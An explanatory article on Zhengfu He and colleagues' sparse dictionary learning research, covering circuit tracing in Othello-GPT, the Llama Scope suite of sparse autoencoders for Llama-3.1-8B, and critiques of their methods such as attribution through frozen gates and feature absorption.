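# Zhengfu He's work on sparse dictionary learning: Othello-GPT, Llama Scope and sparse attention

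## Background: features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Zhengfu He is a computer scientist in Shanghai who works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. His group, OpenMOSS, is led by Xipeng Qiu, belongs to the Shanghai Innovation Institute and works closely with Fudan University. He is first author of three papers on sparse dictionary learning, a technique that rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to a small model that plays the board game Othello. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, scaled it up to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of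 Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, extended it to attention layers, with Junxuan Wang as joint first author. His public record consists of technical papers and tools. A bibliography page, *Zhengfu He*, lists at least 17 papers from 2022 to 2026, the earlier ones on prompt tuning, text diffusion models and the MOSS chatbot. He is also a co-author of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, an open-source library for training and inspecting sparse dictionaries. The three papers contain little about AI risk or policy. *Llama Scope* mentions once, in passing, the possible use of features for "mitigating safety-relevant behaviors", and the Othello paper proposes searching for the features behind a model's wrong outputs as future work. All three papers are joint work, so the views in them should be attributed to all their authors.

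### Inside a transformer

The models in these papers are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and moves in the Othello model. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 128 numbers in the Othello model and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

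Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate in the stack. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process it within one position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side, 32 of them per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. He's papers analyse each head in two halves, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. For a token at position i and an earlier token at position j, it computes, up to a scaling factor,

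score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and the W's are learned matrices. A function called softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights A(i, j) that sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies: from position j to position i it carries A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j.

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. In an induction head, the QK circuit puts most of the attention weight on "Potter", the token that followed the first "Harry". The OV circuit copies information about "Potter" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Potter".

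Once the weights A(i, j) are fixed, a head's output is linear in what it copies. If x_j is a sum of three parts, the output is too, and an analyst can tell exactly how much each part contributed. This is not possible for MLPs, which hold over half of a transformer's parameters. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a and b can each be 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. There is no obvious way to split that 1 into a contribution from a plus a contribution from b.

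### Superposition

Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. In their attention paper, Zhengfu He and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported neurons that respond to mixtures of inputs, such as academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept.

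In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues break the hypothesis down into four assumptions. Decomposability means that an activation is a combination of independent features, each of which a person could interpret. Linearity means that a feature's direction identifies a concept and its length indicates how strongly that concept is present. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction represents gender. Sparsity means that only a few features are active at once. For example, a sentence about chess involves few of the concepts a language model has learned. Overcompleteness means that there are more features than dimensions.

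Overcompleteness would be unworkable without sparsity. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with some of the existing ones. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper on very small networks trained on synthetic data, reports that when features are sparse, a network can compress more than a linear model could, but this causes "interference" that a non-linear function has to filter out. Overlapping features rarely interfere with each other if they rarely occur together.

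He and colleagues call the hypothesis a valuable framework but cite two papers that challenge it. The first, by Engels and colleagues, describes language-model features that need more than one dimension, and *Llama Scope* treats it as a modification of the hypothesis. *Llama Scope* classes the second, by Csordás and colleagues, as a counterexample. In that paper, recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, learned to store sequences in non-linear form. Recurrent networks are not transformers, so the result does not refute linearity for Llama. But it does show that training can produce non-linear representations, which a dictionary of straight directions would describe badly however many entries it had. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still describes superposition as the assumption behind the main dictionary methods.

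### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations x at one chosen place, and train the SAE to reproduce each x by way of a much longer and mostly empty list of numbers. In its basic form, as He and colleagues give it in *Llama Scope*, it has two steps:

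f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation with D numbers into F feature activations, with F much larger than D, and the ReLU sets many of them to zero. The second line, the decoder, computes the reconstruction x̂ by adding up the columns of W_dec, weighted by f(x), plus a constant b_dec. Each column is a direction in the original space, and together the columns form the dictionary.

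Training minimises a loss with two terms, here with the reconstruction error squared, as in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalises activity and equals the sum of all the feature activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so training would have no slope to follow. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

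An invented example in two dimensions shows the parts at work. Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers per token and has to keep track of three concepts: the text is in French, the text is computer code, the text is about chess. Three directions at equal angles around a circle will serve:

- French: d₁ = (1, 0)
- code: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the SAE uses these three directions as both its decoder columns and its encoder rows, with both biases at zero. A French text with strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each row and gets 2 for French, −1 for code and −1 for chess. The two −1s are interference, since the text has nothing to do with code or chess. ReLU sets them to zero, so f(x) = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x.

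The penalty matters because different combinations of the directions can give the same vector. The three directions sum to zero, so 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ equals (2, 0), just as 2d₁ does. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for 2d₁ and 5λ for the other combination, so training favours the description that uses one concept over the one that uses three.

The penalty also leads the SAE to set features slightly below their correct values, which researchers call shrinkage. If λ is 0.2, setting the French feature to 1.9 gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, against 0.40 for the correct value of 2.

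Now suppose a text is both French and code, each with strength 1. Then x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gets 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for chess, and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be. Better encoder weights would not fix this. To give the right value for French alone, for French with code and for French with chess, the French row would have to be at right angles to both d₂ and d₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is. Every point of the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of at most two of the three directions in exactly one way, so there is a unique right answer, but a single matrix multiplication followed by ReLU cannot always compute it. The sparsity assumption helps here, because the failure adds little to the average error if French code is rare.

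A real SAE learns its directions during training, starting from random ones, and the resulting features are numbered but have no names. He and colleagues distinguish two ways to find out what a feature means. In the encoder view, researchers examine which inputs activate the feature and how strongly. In the example, they would collect the texts on which entry 1 is most active, see that all are in French, and name the entry "French". In the decoder view, they examine the direction that the feature writes, which is its column in W_dec, and compare it with the other columns. Entry 1 writes (1, 0) and is at 120 degrees to both its neighbours, so in this tiny dictionary no concept is closer to French than any other. With tens of thousands of entries, the angles are more informative, and related concepts can have similar directions.

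The two views of a feature can differ. For example, a feature might activate only on French text but write a direction that later layers hardly use. A clear name based on the encoder view would correctly describe the feature's inputs, but it wouldn't show whether the model's output depends on the feature.

### From features to circuits

*Intrinsic Structure* attributes this gap to the loss, which measures only how accurately and sparsely the SAE reconstructs one layer's activations x. The loss has no term for the computation that produced x or for the layers that will use it. A trained SAE therefore identifies the features present at one point in the model, while He's work also aims to find how features are connected.

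A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out part of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes circuits as interpretable features and the interactions among them. The standard way to find one is activation patching. The researcher changes an internal activation, for instance to zero or to its average over other inputs, reruns the model from that point, and sees what changes downstream. If zeroing the French feature makes the model continue in English, the original continuation depended on that feature.

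Patching can test an MLP from outside, but the layer's non-linearity still makes it hard to trace how input features produce output features. A transcoder works around this by standing in for the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder row that responds to certain directions in the residual stream and a decoder column that writes another, with a single non-linear step in between. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats SAEs and transcoders as the two dominant kinds of replacement network, and *Llama Scope* includes both.

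*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which He co-authored, gives some evidence that a transcoder is easier to interpret than the MLP it replaces. Three chess players rated units from the network from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were, without knowing which were MLP neurons and which were transcoder features. The neurons averaged 2.05 and the features 4.15. Three raters is a small sample, and consistency concerns only the encoder view, but the gap is wide. The features also scored higher for complexity (2.25 against 1.45), so they were not more consistent because they represented simpler things.

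## Tracing circuits in Othello-GPT without patching

In February 2024, He and colleagues set out to find which features cause another feature to activate, without altering activations and re-running the model. They worked on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learns to predict legal moves in Othello, whether or not they are good. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only the list of squares played so far, not the state of the board.

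Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced the task in 2023 and studied the model with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Non-linear probes could recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Later work found that linear probes also do well if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". But a probe only shows that the board is present in the activations, not how the model computes it. This matters for a version trained on championship games, described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Its move legality and board decoding can both be near-perfect, yet the model predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

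Zhengfu He and colleagues trained their own version of Othello-GPT on about a billion synthetic games. It has 1.2 million parameters and 6 layers instead of the original 8, with 512 neurons in each MLP. They left out dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, because it encourages redundant copies of information. Performance fell slightly, from 99.9% to 99.5%.

### Where to train the dictionaries

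Where the dictionaries are placed affects which circuits they can reveal. He and colleagues see two problems with placing them on the residual stream. If all layers share one dictionary, it has to fit activations whose distribution shifts with depth. If each layer has its own, the stream before a layer and the stream after it are described in different sets of features, so an analyst can't subtract one from the other to see what the layer added. Dictionaries on the hidden neurons of the MLPs need roughly 4 to 16 times as many parameters. Some of their features could also lie in directions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and these would have no effect on later layers.

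They propose decomposing everything written to the residual stream: the token embedding, the output of each attention layer and the output of each MLP. The stream is the sum of these writes, so the input to any layer becomes a sum of features plus reconstruction error.

Each dictionary had 1,024 entries, or features. To interpret a feature, the team took the 2,048 board states, out of 1.2 million, on which it was most active, and plotted properties such as the square just played, the empty squares and the flipped discs. Features in the first layer mostly represented the current move. Features in the middle layers described the board, many in the last attention layer marked empty squares, and many in the last MLP marked legal moves and raised the logits for those moves. The paper reports that the dictionaries found every type of feature known from probing, but not that they found each type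 for every square.

The team says the dictionaries were not well trained. About 75% of the entries in each were dead, which leaves roughly 256 live ones. In the late MLP layers, L0 sometimes came close to 128, the width of the model. At that level the representation is hardly sparse, because it uses about as many terms as the activation has dimensions, and about half the live entries would be active at once. The team suspects that its sparsity penalty was too weak, and also thinks that Othello boards need more simultaneous features than text does.

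### Three kinds of attribution

Suppose a lower-level feature k is active with strength c_k and writes in direction d_k. The aim is to compute how much k contributes to a target feature Y, which is in a later layer and has encoder row e_Y. The calculation depends on which model components lie between the two features.

If it is an attention layer's OV circuit, the calculation is linear once the attention weights are fixed at the values they had on this input. The contribution of feature k at position j to feature Y at position i, through one head, is

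A(i, j) · e_Y W_O W_V (c_k d_k)

The sum of these contributions over heads, positions and features is Y's activation before the ReLU, apart from biases and reconstruction error. Transformers divide activations by their standard deviation before each layer, and He and colleagues treat that divisor as a constant too.

They applied this to a game in which white had just played b-4 at move 8. The most active feature in the third attention layer was L2A474 (layer 2 counting from zero, attention, entry 474). It stood for six squares, with c-3, d-2 and d-4 as "mine" and c-2, d-3 and e-4 as "theirs". Its three largest contributors came from three different moves:

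- Move 6, also white's: a feature for d-2 as "mine", which head 5 copied forward.
- Move 7, black's: a feature for c-2, d-3 and e-4 as "mine". Head 2 carried this forward as "theirs", since the player had changed.
- Move 8: a feature for c-3 and d-4 as "mine", which already reflected the flip of c-3. Head 5 carried this one as well.

In each case a single head supplied 105% to 113% of the contribution, and the other heads had almost no effect. But these three contributors account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. The authors report that most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning, and attribute this to redundancy in the model.

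The QK circuit multiplies two residual-stream vectors together, so its score splits into pairs of features, one at each position:

score(i, j) = Σ_k Σ_m (c_k d_k)ᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ (c_m d_m)

where k runs over the features at position i and m over those at position j. One head in the second attention layer attends to the opponent's moves. For its attention from token 14, a black move, to token 13, a white one, the largest pairs combined features and position embeddings that indicate whose move each token is. That makes sense, because players normally alternate and the position of a move in the list usually gives away its colour.

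But softmax computes each attention weight from the scores of all earlier positions. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. If the second score rises to 2, the first weight falls to 0.5, although the first score hasn't changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains individual scores but not their relative strength. Kamath and colleagues, who split attention scores in the same way in a much larger model, still had to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

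MLPs need a different device, because of their non-linearity. Activation functions such as ReLU can be written as x · σ(x), where σ acts as a gate. For ReLU the gate is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) computes every neuron's gate from the full input x, freezes it, and treats the rest of the MLP as linear:

ADC(k) = e_Y W_out [(W_in c_k d_k) · σ(W_in x)]

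The dot denotes neuron-by-neuron multiplication. The AND-like neuron from the background section computes ReLU(a + b − 1). When a = b = 1, the gate is 1, and ADC assigns 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to the constant, which add up to the neuron's output of 1.

### How the model detects a flipped disc

In the same game, white had played d-2 at move 6, black c-3 at move 7 and white b-4 at move 8. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so the last move flipped c-3 to white. Feature L1M379, in the second MLP layer, already marked c-3 as "mine". To do this, the model has to combine information from at least three squares and detect a white-black-white pattern.

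ADC identified three features of the first attention layer as the largest contributors to L1M379, one for each of the three moves. He and colleagues conclude that the MLP acts as an AND gate on them. An idealised version would be ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which outputs 1 if all three inputs are 1 and 0 if any input is 0.

ADC alone can't establish that this is an AND gate, because it assigns 1 to each input for both the idealised gate and a plain sum a + b + c. The only difference is the constant, which is assigned −2 for the gate. The interpretation is plausible mainly because the rules of Othello require all three discs. The original, larger Othello-GPT provides some support. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found a neuron in the same MLP layer that fires after a flanking move and updates the model's representation of the board to flip the opponent's discs. Singh, Wen and colleagues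 (2025) trained decision trees to predict the activation of individual MLP neurons from the board, and could turn many of the results into readable logical rules.

The model also needs the colour of each disc, and He and colleagues infer that particular heads in the first attention layer supply it. Their evidence is that heads 6 and 7 both contributed to one of the three features, L0A629, while only head 7 drove the other two. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because head 7 took part in all three features and one of the three moves was black's. Head 7's involvement therefore can't by itself mark a disc as white or black.

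In the L0A629 example, two heads jointly drove one feature. He and his coauthors count this as an instance of attention superposition, the hypothesised spreading of one unit of attention behaviour over several heads. They saw no significant superposition in the L2A474 example, where each contribution went through a single head. The L0A629 finding is a single case on a single input, but the hypothesis became the starting point of He's later work on attention.

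### Comparison with patching

The paper presents its method as more efficient than activation patching and less prone to putting the model into states it would never reach by itself. There are two kinds of patching, which require different amounts of computation. In causal patching, the researcher removes a lower-level feature and recomputes everything downstream, which takes on the order of n runs of the whole model for n candidate features. In direct patching, the researcher removes the feature only from the input of the layer under study, which takes n runs of that one layer. He and colleagues say their method requires the same amount of computation as direct patching, so its claimed advantage over direct patching is that it uses only activations the model really produced. They recommend the method as an efficient alternative to ablating features, but don't claim it is overwhelmingly superior.

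In theory, the two approaches should give the same answer for the OV and QK circuits, because their structure is linear. They can differ for MLPs. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) and both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5. ADC assigns 1 to a, but removing a lowers the output by only 0.5, because the output can't go below zero.

To see how much this matters, the team took 10 input sequences and the 3 most active features in each of the 6 MLP layers, for a total of 180 features. For each feature, they listed the 5 most important lower-level features according to ADC and the 5 most important according to direct patching, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four entries would score 4/6, or 0.67, so typically about four of the five agreed. The agreement is decent, but the test covers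 only the most active features and judges ADC against direct patching, a method that the paper criticises.

Later work on larger models gives better evidence for freezing the gate. *RelP* (2025) describes a method that also treats the non-linear part of an activation function as constant. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They tested the circuits on the original model by setting the neurons outside the circuit to their average activation. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly. So a frozen gate can rank components well even in a model thousands of times larger than He's. The result also raises a doubt about dictionaries, because the circuits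 of plain neurons were as sparse as those of SAE features.

### Where the method fails: OR gates

ADC can miss the effect of a feature that raises a target by silencing neurons that oppose the target. A silenced neuron has a gate of zero, so ADC counts everything that passes through it as zero. ADC does capture the effect of a feature that raises the target by activating neurons that support it.

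An OR gate shows the problem. Suppose the target is

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

If a and b are both 0, the neuron outputs 1 and c is 0. If either is 1, the neuron outputs 0 and c is 1. When both are 1, the neuron's input is −1 and its gate is 0, so ADC attributes all of c to the constant 1 and none to a or b. Patching also fails to show their effect if the researcher removes one input at a time. Without a, the neuron's input is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so c is still 1, and the same holds for b.

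ADC attributed feature L4M319 mainly to the bias terms of two dictionaries. He and colleagues conjecture that an OR gate was responsible. They add that patching, in theory, also cannot identify both inputs of an OR gate.

That is true of removal but not of patching in general. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes between noising, which breaks a working run by inserting activations from another input, and denoising, which repairs a broken run by restoring activations from the working one. If the inputs a and b of an OR gate are both 0, restoring either one alone changes the output c from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. With an AND gate, removing either input breaks the output, while restoring only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tests to sort connections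 into AND gates, OR gates and plain sums. Applying both tests to L1M379 would check directly whether the flipped-disc circuit is an AND gate.

ADC also fails when only one input of the OR gate is on. If a = 2 and b = 0, the neuron's input is again −1 and ADC again assigns nothing to a, although removing a would take c from 1 to 0 and so identify a as a cause. He and colleagues reply that silencing opposing neurons can raise a feature only up to a limit set by the biases, and that in practice most MLP features had interpretable contributors and little contribution from biases. How often such redundancy occurs in language models is a separate question. Heimersheim and Nanda compare OR gates to backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the primary head, and Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function.

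### Transformer Pathology

He and colleagues were most excited about an application they called Transformer Pathology, which traces a model's wrong outputs to the features that cause them. They had a guess about how errors arise in Othello-GPT. Its attention heads copy information from earlier moves, and some of that information is out of date because discs have flipped since. Newer features normally outweigh the old ones. If they didn't, the model would use the wrong board state and might predict an illegal move. He and colleagues did not test this guess, and they postponed the project because of the quality of their dictionaries.

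Research on the larger Othello-GPT has since made some progress on detecting errors, but less on explaining them. Cao and colleagues found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. They also built a detector that measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Running it on the features of one type of SAE raised this to about 75%. The detector doesn't identify which feature caused an error, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

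The circuits traced in Othello-GPT are too few to explain the whole model. Zhengfu He and colleagues write that their analysis covers certain inputs and that they claim "no universal understanding of Othello-GPT".

### Replacing the MLP instead of approximating it

Three months later, in May 2024, He's group published a different approach to the MLP problem. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, including He, 2024) replaces the MLPs in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, with transcoders, rather than studying an Othello model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also explored transcoders for circuit analysis that year.

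A transcoder also has a ReLU, but it is easier to trace than an MLP because the ReLU acts on the features themselves. In an MLP, the path from feature k to feature Y runs through hundreds or thousands of neurons, and with ADC its strength depends on which gates are open, so it changes from one input to the next. In a transcoder, if an upstream feature with activation c_k writes direction d_k and an active transcoder feature has encoder row e_Y, the contribution is c_k times e_Y · d_k. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If one feature was the main cause of another's activation in one sentence, it will probably activate that feature again in the next, unless other features counteract it.

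With attention weights fixed, the active features form a graph in which every edge is linear. To find the part of the graph that matters for a given output, the team developed Hierarchical Attribution. It works backwards from the output and scores each feature by its activation times its gradient. If a score falls below a threshold, the method drops the feature immediately, so the scores of features further back don't include effects that pass through it. Standard attribution drops weak features only at the end. Across 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, the hierarchical version consistently recovered more of the output for a given number of features. It needs one forward and one backward pass, rather than a separate run for each feature.

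One circuit they traced explains how the model copies "M" in a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice. A feature on the second "Web" raises the logit for "M". One "M" feature at the earlier occurrence supplied 35% of that feature's activation, and the next seven contributors supplied another 33%, mostly through one induction head. The head's attention score came mainly from the pairing of a "Web" feature at the later position with a "previous token was Web" feature at the earlier one.

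A second result shows that features can reveal differences that an analysis of attention heads misses. GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and it does the same when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". The same heads are involved in both cases, but the features are completely different. If "Mary" comes after "and", the model identifies the name through a feature for the second member of a pair. If "Mary" comes first, the model relies instead on a feature that marks a central person or object in the text.

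The graph is linear without approximation, as Ge and colleagues say, but its transcoders only approximate the MLPs. The first layer's transcoder repaired 99.7% of the damage caused by removing the MLP's output, but the last layer's repaired only 77%. The reconstruction errors have no interpretation, so the team removes them from the graph before looking for circuits. Transcoders also don't guarantee a solution to the OR-gate problem. The graph contains only active features, so if an input acts by silencing a transcoder feature, the graph has no edge for that effect. The edge weights hold for every input, but the circuits still come from individual prompts, and Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis might not generalise to other settings.

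## Llama Scope: 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B

In October 2024, He's group moved from small models to Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Scope is a public suite of 256 dictionaries for this model. The group trained four kinds of dictionary for each of the 32 layers. Three reconstruct the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and the fourth, a transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each layer has two dictionaries of each kind, one with 32,768 features (8 times the model's 4,096 dimensions) and one with 131,072, for a total of about 21 million features.

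He and colleagues hope the suite will give researchers a "common language", letting them discuss the same numbered features instead of each training their own autoencoders. Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million features at Anthropic and 16 million at OpenAI, but each covered a single layer of a proprietary model. The closest counterpart was Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for its Gemma 2 models. It also covers every layer, but its training text is proprietary, while Llama Scope used the public SlimPajama dataset.

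Storage is a major obstacle to training at this scale. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at one position takes about 8,000. Industrial labs saved the activations to disk before training, which Zhengfu He's team estimates would require about 2 terabytes of storage and very fast drives. The team instead ran Llama during training and discarded the activations after use. A single A100 graphics processor can then train an SAE on a model of this size, but Llama has to process the text again for each new dictionary width.

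### Three changes to TopK autoencoders

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the TopK SAE in 2024 to avoid the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes in a basic SAE. The TopK SAE keeps the K largest feature activations for each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. Llama Scope uses K = 50 and changes the design in three ways.

The first change is to rank features by their activation times the length of their decoder column. A feature with activation 2 and a column of length 3 adds more to the reconstruction than one with activation 4 and a column of length 1. The original design resets every column to length 1 after each training step. Zhengfu He and his colleagues let the lengths vary during training and rescale the columns to length 1 only afterwards, in a way that leaves the output unchanged. In their comparison, the original design explained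 at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but they suspect a bug in their implementation of it, so this isn't good evidence that the change helps.

The second change is K-annealing, which lowers K from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training. Without annealing, the features of one layer-15 dictionary didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through training. Annealing saved time, but both versions ended with the same reconstruction error.

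After training, the team replaces the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 features are active on average. Each feature then activates independently of the others. Suppose K is 2 and three features have activations of 5, 3 and 2.9. TopK drops the third only because two others are stronger, while a threshold of 1 would keep all three. On a simpler token, the same threshold might keep only one. On the 32 smaller residual-stream dictionaries, sparsity and reconstruction error were nearly identical under the two rules.

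### Tests of the dictionaries

Zhengfu He and colleagues compared their TopK SAEs with plain SAEs on 50 million tokens of held-out text. In layers 7, 15 and 23, TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50, with equal or better reconstruction and Delta LM loss. The wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better at the same L0. Residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than those at other positions. They conjecture that some features are spread over several layers, so a single component's output contains only a small part of them.

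To measure interpretability, they drew 128 features from the smaller residual-stream dictionary of each of the same three layers, for both TopK and plain SAEs, 768 in total. GPT-4o read the 20 contexts on which each feature was most active, described the feature and scored its consistency from 1 to 5. The scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of SAE. The team also checked some of the features by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable, in line with the automated scores. They didn't try to separate scores of 2 to 5 by hand because they found those levels hard to distinguish clearly.

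The scores cover only the strongest activations. In plain SAEs, weak activations tend to fit a feature's description less well, and TopK removes many of them. Zhengfu He and colleagues acknowledge that the test would not have detected whether this made features cleaner.

The scores are also based on the encoder view, so they don't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied this effect for SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models by comparing each feature's weights with the model's vocabulary. In Llama's early layers, many features respond to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none directly promote a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, over half do. For Llama and one of the Gemma models, Liu and Deng then paired features that promote such a group with comparable features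 that don't, and tested the effect of switching each one off. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the feature with a coherent group changed the score of the feature's main token more than switching off the other did. A description based on top activations may therefore be much less informative about a feature's effect in one layer than in another.

The dictionaries performed only mildly worse on texts longer than those used in training. He and colleagues had trained them on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens each. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

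They then used about 4,000 chats to test the residual-stream dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. They saw no significant decline except in the dictionaries for the final layer. With the wider layer-15 dictionary, Delta LM loss was 0.162 for the base model and 0.090 for the instruction-tuned one. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 15% for the base model and 9% for the tuned one. He and colleagues caution that the lower Delta LM loss doesn't mean the dictionaries suit the tuned model better. Predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors in the activations.

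### Do wider dictionaries learn new features?

A wider dictionary could reconstruct activations better without finding any new concepts, for example by giving frequent combinations such as "red triangle" their own entries when "red" and "triangle" already have theirs. Zhengfu He and colleagues argue that their wider dictionaries do learn new features, based on one case study in layer 15.

Zhengfu He and colleagues started from a feature that activates on historical events harmful to humanity. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, to find the features with the most similar decoder directions: 6 from the smaller TopK dictionary, 6 from a plain SAE of the same size and 24 from the wider TopK dictionary. GPT-4o's descriptions of all 36 features fitted the theme. On a two-dimensional map of their directions, large wars formed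 one group, while pandemics, climate change and financial crises appeared elsewhere.

To check that this closeness was not due to chance, the team calculated how similar random directions would be. Among F random directions in D dimensions, the probability that even one pair has a similarity above

ε = √(12 ln F / D)

is about 2/F. This gives 0.174 for the smaller dictionaries and 0.186 for the wider one. In simulations, the most similar random pairs reached only 0.09 and 0.10. The lowest similarity among the 36 features was 0.28, well above all of these values. But that is a low bar, because the team had selected the features for their similarity to one of them. Typical pairs of features from the same dictionary would have made a more informative baseline.

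The main example of a new feature is one in the wider dictionary that activates only on Brexit. The closest feature in the smaller dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. He and colleagues conclude that the wider dictionary's features are not merely linear combinations of those in the smaller one, but comparing a feature with one neighbour at a time doesn't show this. The smaller dictionary's 32,768 learned directions almost certainly span all 4,096 dimensions, so some combination of them will produce the Brexit direction exactly. A more useful test would be whether a combination of just a few is enough.

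Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites this result. The same method could test whether the wider dictionary's Brexit feature is a new basic concept. It might split the feature into Britain, the European Union and referendums, in which case the feature would just be a convenient label for that combination.

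Brexit could also be feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "mathematics" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting is often harmless, but Chanin and colleagues describe a harmful form they call absorption. Whenever the word "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true. An SAE can represent both facts with a single active feature if it adds some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switches the general feature off for that word. Reconstruction stays the same and fewer features are active, so training favours this solution.

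Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, where one feature activated on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

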